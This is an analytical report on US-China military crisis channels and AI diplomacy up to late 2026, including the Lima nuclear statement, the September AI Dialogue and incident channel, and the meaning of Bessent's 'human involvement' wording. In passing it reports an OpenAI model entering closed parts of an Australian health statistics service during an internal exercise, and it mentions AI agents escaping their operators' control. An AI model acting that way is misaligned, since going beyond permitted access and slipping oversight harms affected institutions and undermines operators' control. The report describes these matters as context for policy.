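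Officials from both militaries also met by video that month in a new working group on crisis communication. The Pentagon said in a statement quoted by the South China Morning Post that the two sides had agreed on the importance of "timely communication during a crisis". On 30 October General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to assure him that no attack was coming. Milley called again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol. He later told the Senate that he made the calls because intelligence showed the Chinese were worried about an attack.

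No clash followed. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether one would have happened without the calls, but unlike in 2001, an American with an urgent message was able to reach a Chinese general with enough authority. Relations were poor at the time, so good relations can't be a strict requirement. It may have mattered more that Beijing wanted to hear this particular message.

By August 2021, China had resumed talks with the new Biden administration on climate, trade and diplomacy, but the Carnegie Endowment (2021) observed that China still seemed reluctant to reopen crisis communication channels.

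### Suspension and restoration, 2022 to 2024

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China claims the island as its territory and regards such visits as support for Taiwanese independence. The PLA sent large forces to sea and fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan. On 5 August, the same week, China cancelled the annual defence policy talks and talks between regional commanders. It also cancelled the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement, the main forum for preventing accidents at sea. Some contact continued, and the two countries' defence ministers met in Cambodia that November.

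On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off the coast of South Carolina. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The two sides had built a telephone link for such moments 15 years earlier, but China declined the call. Its defence ministry said that by shooting down the balloon the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue. The refusal did little harm because the incident caused no deaths and did not lead to a wider confrontation, but refusing a call after a collision that killed sailors could do much more.

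That June, Austin hoped to meet the next Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu, at a security conference in Singapore, but they had only a quick exchange at a dinner, The Express Tribune reported. Beijing objected to the sanctions that Washington had imposed on Li in 2018 over arms purchases from Russia and had not lifted.

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to restore military communication when they met in California in November 2023. Immediately after the summit, none of the talks had a date, and China had no defence minister because Xi had removed Li the month before. Stokes warned that the two sides often agree to talk "and then the meetings never happen", but this time they did. General Charles Q. Brown Jr., Milley's successor, held a video call with his Chinese counterpart, Liu Zhenli, in December, and The Diplomat (2024) dates the resumption of military communication to that call. The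 annual defence policy talks followed at the Pentagon on 8 and 9 January 2024. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*, they were the first formal in-person encounter between the two militaries in four years. The maritime talks resumed in Hawaii in April.

The Pentagon also reported fewer risky intercepts after the summit. The timing suggests that an order from China's leadership produced both this drop and the restored talks. If Xi wanted calmer relations, he could tell his officers to attend meetings and his pilots to keep their distance, and talks and safe flying would then rise and fall together without one causing the other.

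In November 2024, Defence Minister Dong Jun declined to meet Austin at a regional gathering in Laos, and Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. The refusal was the first breakdown in high-level military talks between the two countries in a year, according to Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*.

### Nuclear talks that lasted one meeting

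Talks about nuclear weapons have made even less progress. The first Trump administration tried to bring China into its negotiations with Russia on limiting nuclear arms. Beijing refused, arguing that Washington and Moscow should act first because their arsenals were much larger. In 2024, the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American stockpile. But China's arsenal was growing quickly, and the Pentagon expected it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030.

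On 6 November 2023, shortly before the summit in California, officials from the State Department and China's foreign ministry met in Washington to discuss arms control and nonproliferation. The American side suggested ways to reduce nuclear risks. Six months later, American officials said China had not given a substantive answer or agreed to a second meeting. On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry suspended the talks and said American arms sales to Taiwan had destroyed the political atmosphere for them.

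The suspension ended a process that had hardly begun. If China had little interest in the American proposals, the arms sales to Taiwan gave it a convenient reason to stop. It is difficult for outsiders to tell whether China disliked the negotiation or was angry about Taiwan, because it would make the same announcement in either case.

Some nuclear contact continued, however. In September 2024, two months after the suspension, China notified the United States before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. In November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither step required China to limit its arsenal or open it to inspection.

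Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia took up the subject again when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) listed nuclear risks among the subjects they had agreed on. EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) described the result as general language without specific steps to carry it out.

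### The memorandum promised in 2026

The two militaries have since started to rebuild their channels again. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dong Jun in Malaysia and announced that they would "set up military-to-military channels", The Watch, a US military magazine, reported. The maritime talks took place in Hawaii later that month, and China's embassy called them "productive", according to the Daily Tribune's *China, U.S. meet as tensions simmer* (2025). By July 2026, communication between the militaries was "stronger than it has been in years", according to Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China. Smith was speaking at the Chinese embassy in Washington, where Ambassador Xie Feng welcomed the improvement and then named four "red lines" for the United States: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development (Robson,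 2026).

Xi made a state visit to Washington that September. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists the AI Dialogue and the incident channel together as the seventh outcome. After the numbered list, it reports that the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" and to keep searching for the remains of missing American servicemen. That passage mentions neither AI nor uncrewed systems. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, called the Chinese statement "light on details", and neither government has published a draft of the memorandum.

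American and Chinese officials met over the next two months, but no signature was announced. In October China sent an attaché from its Manila embassy instead of Dong Jun to a meeting of Southeast Asian defence ministers that Hegseth attended, according to CNA's *China defence chief’s absence at ASEAN meeting a missed opportunity for talks* (2026). The working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, led by Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of China. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reported that they discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The Pentagon calls the group annual, but this was only its fourth meeting since 2020. In Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), a spokesman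 for China's defence ministry praised "strategic communication" with the American military on 13 November but did not mention a date for signing.

Two days later, the Russian magazine *Profil* summarised a South China Morning Post report on the negotiations. Unnamed sources in that report said that the two sides hoped to reach agreement before the Shenzhen summit, but that unspecified differences inside the American administration were slowing progress.

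Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed at the summit to draw up an action plan for relations and that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, but it did not mention the memorandum. Neither government had announced a signed memorandum by early December 2026. The maritime talks took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reported that officers reviewed how the two sides had followed the 2014 encounter rules over the past year and settled an agenda for 2027.

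If the final text leaves out AI and uncrewed systems, officers may not know which channel to use. Suppose a Chinese drone crashes into an American destroyer, and nobody yet knows whether the operator, the software or a broken part was to blame. The Americans could treat the crash as a military crisis or as an AI incident. If each has its own channel, they might lose time choosing, or warn civilian officials while the naval commanders wait on the other channel.

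### Safety equipment or a reward for good relations?

American officials usually describe crisis channels as a safety measure that two militaries operating close together need most during a dispute. Beijing has more often treated military talks as dependent on good relations. It has suspended them to show displeasure and has expected Washington to repair the political damage before they resume.

The history of suspensions only partly supports each description. Kan and the Congressional Research Service document most of this table's cases up to 2018.

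| Year | Who cut back | What they withheld | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | United States | Military contacts and arms sales | The killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square |
| 2001 | United States | Visits by ships and aircraft, social contacts | The EP-3 collision |
| 2008 and 2010 | China | Military exchanges | Arms sales to Taiwan |
| 2018 | United States | China's invitation to a large naval exercise | Chinese military build-up in the South China Sea |
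| 2018 | China | Some military contacts | An arms sale to Taiwan and sanctions on a PLA department |
| 2022 | China | Commanders', policy and maritime talks | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan |
| 2024 | China | Nuclear talks, then a ministers' meeting | Arms sales to Taiwan |

The United States has used military contacts to send political messages too. After the 2001 collision, a Pentagon memo outlined a complete suspension of contacts, and only a White House objection stopped it. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld instead approved contacts case by case because, he said, "it really wasn't business as usual". Since 2001, however, the United States has mostly withheld visits, exercises and ceremonies, whereas China withheld maritime safety talks in 2022 and refused a call during an incident in 2023. The American description of channels as safety equipment therefore fits crisis calls fairly well but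 fits the rest of the military relationship poorly.

Taiwan was at least part of the reason for every Chinese suspension in the table. Beijing does not object to hotlines in general. Before Li Shangfu declined to meet formally with Austin at the Singapore conference in June 2023, he oversaw the signing of an agreement with Singapore that included a secure defence telephone link. USIP's *Three Takeaways on U.S.-China Relations After the Shangri-La Summit* described it as part of a Chinese effort to build crisis links with partners in the region. China was thus more willing to open a line with a friendly country it was unlikely to fight than to use one with its main rival.

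But talks have not simply followed the state of relations. Li Zuocheng took Milley's calls, and China announced its missile test in 2024, even when relations were poor. A larger exception came after December 2025, when the Trump administration approved about $11 billion in arms for Taiwan. China imposed sanctions on American defence companies, but the maritime talks still met twice in 2026. Going by Beijing's earlier practice, a sale of that size would have been enough to suspend them. Xi was then working towards summits and a trade deal with Trump, and may not have wanted to put them at risk by suspending the talks.

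Bargaining explains these cases better than the general state of relations does. China withholds what Washington most wants when it hopes to change American policy, and keeps talking when it has more to gain from the talks or from the wider relationship. This would explain why crisis channels lagged behind climate and trade talks in 2021, even though a general decline in relations should have held back all three. It also means that the more often American officials call a hotline essential, the more China can expect to gain by threatening not to answer it. Kan noted a debate in Washington about whether officials gave the PLA leverage by placing so much value on contacts.

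Some Chinese officials also have a military reason for reluctance. They compare a hotline to a seat belt for a speeding driver, because American commanders may send more ships and aircraft close to China's coast if they know a call can stop an accident from becoming a war. These officials see some danger as useful because it discourages the patrols, so an American offer of a safer channel looks to them like a request to make American surveillance less risky.

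In the promised memorandum, the terms for suspending contact matter at least as much as a new phone line. The two militaries could agree that visits and policy talks may stop during a dispute over Taiwan but that duty officers will still answer emergency calls. They could also test the line every week so that a call would not need special political approval. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the September agreements suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", though so far its durability has depended on two leaders wanting to keep meeting.

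## What have the two governments agreed about AI since 2023?

Officials have negotiated about AI largely outside the military channels. Diplomats led the first talks, in 2024, and trade negotiators took over in 2026. By early December 2026, these talks and the leaders' meetings had produced a promise about nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue, a channel for warnings about AI incidents, and an understanding about military decisions. Both governments made the first three public. The understanding about military decisions goes furthest, but the main evidence for it is an American official's statement in a television interview.

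### Woodside and Geneva, 2023 to 2024

Biden and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, where they also agreed to restore military communication. A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, had reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and out of the control of nuclear warheads. They announced no such pledge and promised only to talk. The White House reported that the leaders saw a need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, and Beijing listed a government dialogue on AI among the summit's results.

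The talks took six months to arrange, and the two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The ministry said that Chinese officials responsible for science, economic planning, the internet and industry also took part, as did US Commerce Department officials, but it named no defence body on either side.

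The American delegation wanted to compare how each government assesses and manages the risks of advanced AI, and had said beforehand that it would not negotiate over US restrictions on technology exports. It also complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation protested against those restrictions and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Both sides called the discussion constructive, but they issued no joint statement and set no date for another session.

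In August 2024 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing, and Chinese officials said afterwards that a second round of AI talks would follow at an appropriate time. None took place while Biden was in office. The United States did not want to negotiate its export rules in a meeting about safety, and China had little to gain from talks that excluded those rules, its main complaint.

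The two governments agreed more readily in larger groups, as long as the subject was civilian. In November 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI, both of which were limited to non-military uses. The American resolution was about safe AI, and the Chinese one was about helping poorer countries develop their own AI.

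### The Lima statement

At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They added that both countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". American officials had wanted the statement on nuclear weapons for months. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, urged China and Russia to match the commitments to such control that the United States, Britain and France had already made.

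The nuclear promise is the firmest agreement the two governments have made about military AI, because both published it in nearly the same words. It covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the warning system that detects an attack or the software that lays out the possible responses. A leader could therefore keep the Lima promise and still order a launch because of an AI system's false alarm. The Pentagon had gone further in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

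The promise probably required little of China in 2024. China has long pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and its top leaders keep tight control of the arsenal, so few officials in Beijing would have supported a system that fires by itself. That could change if China adopts a policy of launching a counter-strike on warning, before enemy missiles land, as the Pentagon believes it is preparing to do. Such a policy would leave Chinese leaders only minutes to decide, which would give planners more reason to automate.

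Biden and Xi attached no definitions, no means of checking and no further meeting to the statement. Biden left office two months later.

### Busan and Beijing, 2025 to 2026

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. They mainly discussed tariffs, rare earth metals, soybeans and fentanyl. Chinese officials listed AI, along with telephone fraud and infectious disease, among the subjects on which the countries could cooperate, but neither government announced talks on AI.

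AI had moved up the agenda by the time Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026. Anthropic had recently alarmed officials in Washington and elsewhere with Mythos, a model that could carry out powerful cyber attacks. Bessent said the two countries could have good discussions about AI because the United States was in the lead, and he doubted they would be having them if China were as far ahead. But Trump and Xi signed no new deals in Beijing, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). In late July, two months before Xi was due to make his return visit, the Trump administration announced plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters as threats to national security.

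### September 2026: the AI Dialogue and the incident channel

Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, met in the United States on the weekend of 19 and 20 September to prepare for Xi's state visit. The talks were mainly about trade, but Bessent concentrated on a system for each government to alert the other to a serious AI incident. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November. They would discuss an emergency hotline and try to agree on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape their operators' control.

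Bessent called the weekend's talks "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026), and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, then said the two countries had held their "first dialogue on AI" under their regular trade consultations. The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva, so he presumably meant the first within the trade talks.

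Moving AI into the trade talks, which had reached their eighth round, made it part of a series of meetings that both leaders wanted to continue. The Geneva dialogue had stood alone and was easy to drop. But a treasury secretary and a vice premier for the economy have no authority over armed forces, and either side can now hold up AI safety talks to get its way on trade.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes from both governments' passages on AI, which are nearly identical.

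| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
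| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

According to Berkowitz, the White House also reported that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though the Chinese text keeps "AI". This difference in wording could lead to a dispute over which systems are covered if the governments ever write rules. An American lawyer could argue that "super intelligence" means only the most advanced models and excludes the simple image-recognition program in a missile.

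Neither passage mentions weapons or armed forces, and Xinhua listed the militaries' promised memorandum separately.

Xi sounded keener than Trump. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump also said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A dialogue and a phone line were compatible with that position because neither would slow American companies down.

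### Two agendas for November

Bessent set out his aims for the next round in a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private New York body that promotes contact between the countries. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also wanted to finish setting up the alert channel. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) adds that each country would use the channel to report serious incidents involving its own models.

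Bessent was describing what the American side wanted and expected, and he did not mention armed forces in the passages that reporters quoted. At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture and for careful handling of differences, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the event. The report gives no response from him to Bessent's plans for AI.

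Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described Chinese hopes for the session in a commentary, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told its writer that time had been short in September and that the two countries would take up specifics in November. The commentary proposes that the governments agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. It also proposes that they settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to report, and that they bring more countries into the discussion.

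Only incident reporting is on both lists, and neither includes military use. The Chinese list omits Bessent's proposal to compare tests, though the two sides could hardly define a serious loss of control without discussing how to test for it. Involving more countries is likely to meet resistance in Washington, where Kratsios warned in September against a drift towards global governance.

On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert.

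The September texts contain no guidance on which AI incidents the two governments should report to each other. In June 2026, for example, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, one of the company's models entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI disclosed the incident and said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing. The model was American, which fits Bessent's description, but the damage was small and the victim was Australia. Reporting every such case would soon make serious warnings easy to miss and give a rival government a list of failures by the reporting country's companies, while reporting only disasters might mean warning the other government too late.

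### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Trump raised trade, American farmers and Iran in his opening remarks, and new American limits on AI chips had just added to the friction between the two countries. The meeting lasted about an hour, and with so many other topics to discuss, the two leaders had little time to work out the details of an agreement on military AI.

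Afterwards Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Two months earlier he had been reluctant to add any. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, which he counted among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne reported that he also said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. In the same interview he urged American laboratories to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models.

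China's English-language account of the meeting does not confirm the military point. Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it "always remains under human control". That principle is broad enough to include weapons, but Xi did not mention them in the remarks Xinhua reported. Xinhua also attributed the principle to Xi, whereas it wrote that "the two sides agreed" when describing the planned action plan for relations.

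China itself published the sentence on nuclear weapons after Lima, so its officials do not routinely omit military AI. Perhaps they regarded the Shenzhen exchange as a shared sentiment, while Bessent described it as an agreement. They may also have accepted the principle privately but preferred not to have it quoted back to them while the People's Liberation Army develops autonomous drones. A summary of an hour's talk can also omit points simply to save space. Nothing in Beijing's account contradicts Bessent, and a promise of human control over all AI would logically include military AI.

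The understanding therefore covers more than the Lima statement, but the evidence for it is weaker. It is also in doubt because Bessent runs the Treasury, and his statements on television do not bind American military officers. For the promise to take effect, the Pentagon would have to write it into Directive 3000.09 or an order to commanders, and China's Central Military Commission, through which Xi commands the armed forces, would have to issue something similar.

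The same day, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which would be a natural place to extend the Lima promise from launch decisions to warning systems. But they set no time frame, and according to Reuters, Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration.

### Did the AI Dialogue meet in November?

It is unclear whether the November session took place. According to EconoTimes, two days before the Shenzhen summit the governments had not announced a separate date for the session. News coverage of the summit did not make this clear either. Gilad Abiri (2026) wrote in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin on 24 November, that the two countries had agreed to discuss AI risks. Abiri proposed that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A caption with the article still described the next dialogue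 as planned for November.

The November exchange may have been the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen itself, or officials may have met alongside it. The Straits Times reported that Bessent, who travelled there with Trump, expected the meeting to "advance" the dialogue. If the governments count the presidents' hour-long meeting as the exchange, they kept to their timetable but cannot have made much progress on reporting rules.

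There is no public list of participants, so nobody outside the two governments can say whether a defence official took part. The earlier rounds give little reason to think one did. China's foreign ministry named no defence officials at Geneva, and trade negotiators conducted the September talks. The absence of defence officials would matter in practice because Bessent can promise that humans will be involved in military decisions, but he is poorly placed to say what American drone operators do now or to ask a Chinese colonel what Chinese operators do.

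### "Any military decisions" and "major military actions"

Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but in the same sentence he set a different limit, that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A little later he said that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

"Any military decisions" covers everything from a nuclear strike to the route of a supply truck, but it requires only that a human be "involved". That could mean approving each decision, watching with the power to stop it, or having written the system's instructions the day before. On the loosest reading, any weapon that a person switched on would comply. "Major military actions" covers far less but seems to require more, since a system that may not be autonomous can't just run on instructions from the day before.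 The version about launching operations is the weakest, because it requires a person only at the start.

Suppose a warning system reports incoming missiles and a program prepares a nuclear counter-strike. Both limits, like the Lima promise, forbid the program to fire by itself, since a nuclear strike is major by any definition. The limits differ on what software may do in the minutes before, such as putting bombers on alert or sending mobile missile launchers out of their garages. The limit on military decisions would require a human to be involved in these steps. The limit on major actions might not, although the other side's satellites would see the steps and its generals might take them for preparations to strike first.

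Neither limit stops a leader from relying on a machine's advice or clearly rules out an arrangement like Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s in case an attack killed its leaders. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the top command failed, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a bunker. Humans were still involved, but their only information would have come from the system.

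Suppose a commander sends 200 drones to sink landing craft, and the swarm's software chooses which boat each drone attacks. If each choice is a military decision and "involved" means approval, a person must approve 200 attacks. One operator with a minute to do this would have less than a third of a second for each, which is too little time to judge any of them. In practice, the rule would therefore forbid the swarm to choose its targets. It would also forbid the automatic mode of the Phalanx and Type 1130 guns. Both navies rely on those guns, so it is hard to believe that either president meant this.

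The wording "any military decisions" permits the swarm if the commander's original order counts as involvement. "Major military actions" probably permits it too if officials judge each sinking separately, because the loss of one boat is not major. If they judge the attack as a whole, it may well be major, and then the swarm could not choose its own targets. The swarm complies with the version about launching operations because a commander launched it.

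In a cyber attack, an AI agent working for a military command might find a flaw in the software of a rival's port, break in and move from computer to computer looking for the system that controls the cranes. It would make thousands of small choices along the way. A strict reading of "any military decisions" would require a human for all of them, which would remove the reason for using an agent. A looser reading would require human approval before the break-in and again before the agent did any damage.

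"Major military actions" is harder to apply here than to missiles or drones, because the scale of a cyber attack often becomes clear only later. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It spread around the world, crippled the shipping company Maersk and did about $10 billion of damage, by an American government estimate. Beforehand, an official might not have considered an attack on some Ukrainian businesses major. An agent that is only hiding in the port's network has not yet done anything major, but the country that finds it may disagree.

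The word "military" creates another problem, because either limit, read literally, could restrain America's National Security Agency but not China's Ministry of State Security. The NSA, which does much of America's electronic spying, belongs to the Department of War, while the ministry, to which American officials attribute many of China's intrusions, is a civilian body. Chinese negotiators could raise a similar complaint about the CIA, which is also civilian.

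Of the three versions, the one about launching operations would be the easiest for both armed forces to accept, because they would have to change almost nothing. A strict reading of "any military decisions" would require major changes, including to the rules for weapons that both countries already use. Bessent moved between these versions within one interview, which suggests that the presidents agreed on a principle but not on a text. Negotiators could still turn the principle into a rule, but they would first have to decide what "involved" and "major" mean and who is responsible for forces that are not formally military.

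### The next meeting

By early December 2026, neither government had published a signed text of the Shenzhen understanding or a definition of its terms. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. Trade may crowd out AI there as well. The two governments still have to complete the planned tariff cuts, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to Ng.

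Even a modest agreement in Miami would be worth having. In Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on one sentence, and both governments published it. If Trump and Xi did the same for military decisions, each government could at least quote the other's words back to it, and officers on both sides would know which of Bessent's versions their presidents meant.

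## Which practical measures have been proposed, and how would they work?

If Trump and Xi publish a sentence on military decisions, officials will still need procedures to carry it out. American and Chinese experts have been drafting such procedures since 2019. Most are confidence-building measures, under which the two armed forces would warn each other, follow common rules at sea or explain how they test their software.

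### A drone seized in the South China Sea

On 15 December 2016, the crew of the *Bowditch*, an American survey ship, were recovering two underwater drones about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines when sailors from a Chinese navy ship took one of the drones in a small boat. The Americans radioed to ask for it back, and the Chinese crew acknowledged the call but sailed off. The Pentagon said the drone had been measuring the water's temperature and salinity, and that it was a "sovereign immune" vessel, which other states may not seize. China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and picked it up to protect passing ships. China returned the drone five days later.

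Nobody fired, and sailors on both ships could see what was happening. Suppose a similar encounter takes place between two robot boats, each supervised by satellite from shore. The American boat is mapping the seabed, and the Chinese boat is following it. The American boat loses its satellite link but carries on. The Chinese boat's software gets no reply to its radio calls, classifies the silent boat as a hazard to shipping and moves in to tow it away. The American boat turns sharply to avoid a collision, which happens to point it at a Chinese frigate. The Chinese boat's software classifies the turn as an attack and opens fire. American officers know only that China has destroyed their boat, while Chinese officers know only that the boat answered no calls and turned towards their frigate.

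### The expert dialogues

The longest-running attempt to draft measures for such cases is a Track 2 dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, described its first three meetings in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020). The experts discussed whether to put some targets, places and training data off limits for AI weapons. One idea was for each side to promise not to corrupt the other's data to make its systems mistake civilian targets for military ones. The experts agreed that AI weapons should obey the laws of war and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". Like the American directive, this wording leaves open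 what counts as appropriate.

A month later, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre published a fuller list of measures in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Scharre had earlier led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09. Horowitz and Scharre offered the measures as ideas to examine and gave the drawbacks of each. Few people took up the work at first. A charitable fund later gave CNAS $100,000 to study one of the ideas. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one person at a workshop for that project believed the participants had spent more hours on such measures that day than anyone had in all previous years.

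*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) proposed that Biden and Xi begin with a private meeting, where each would explain which dangers he saw and what his government was doing about them. They would then appoint a group of American and Chinese scientists to prepare their next discussion. Formal negotiations and an international agency would follow. The two presidents met at Woodside that November but did not set up such a group.

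Governments keep "total deniability" about such talks, the American participant David Edelman said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). But the experts sometimes reach a position before their governments do. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that by April 2024 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. That was seven months before the Lima statement, though it is unclear whether the experts influenced the statement.

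### Agreed definitions

A lack of shared definitions limited the dialogue's early meetings, according to Brookings (2025). Each team therefore wrote its own entry for a term, drawing on its government's documents where it could, and the two teams then compared their entries. They did not try to write a common dictionary. They published their first glossaries in 2024. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 more terms about AI risks, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

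Comparing the American and Chinese glossaries is useful because it shows where they define the same term differently, as with "meaningful human control". In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the phrase means that operators make informed decisions, know enough about the target and the weapon to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have the training and equipment to control the weapon. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) notes that the phrase is not an official military term, and takes it to mean that a human confirms critical steps, including immediately before a strike.

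The Chinese entry is stricter about timing. Suppose an operator sends a drone to hunt for tanks in an area the operator knows well. That knowledge at launch might satisfy the American definition, but a strike without further approval from the operator would not meet the Chinese one. Negotiators who had not compared the entries could sign a promise of "meaningful human control" and discover the difference only after an attack.

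The 2016 dispute was also partly about definitions, since the United States called the drone a sovereign vessel and China called it an unidentified device. Both glossaries have an entry for uncrewed underwater vehicles that covers the drone, but neither entry settles whether another navy may pick one up. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea doesn't settle this either, because it defines a warship partly by its crew. The two governments could agree on a list of uncrewed craft that neither will seize.

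One objection to glossaries is that they bind nobody, and that diplomats can argue about words for years to avoid arguing about weapons. The American glossary states that official policy overrides it. But Horowitz and Scharre blame the weakness of international rules on cyber attacks partly on the lack of agreed basic definitions, and partly on some countries' wish to avoid limits. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, that the exercise was also "about understanding why we define things differently".

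### Encounter rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft

The model for encounter rules is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of collisions and mock attacks between their navies. It bars crews from aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships or shining searchlights at their bridges. It also requires them to signal their manoeuvres and give notice of dangerous exercises, and officers from the two navies meet every year to review complaints. The meetings continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War. Dangerous incidents became rarer but did not stop. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there.

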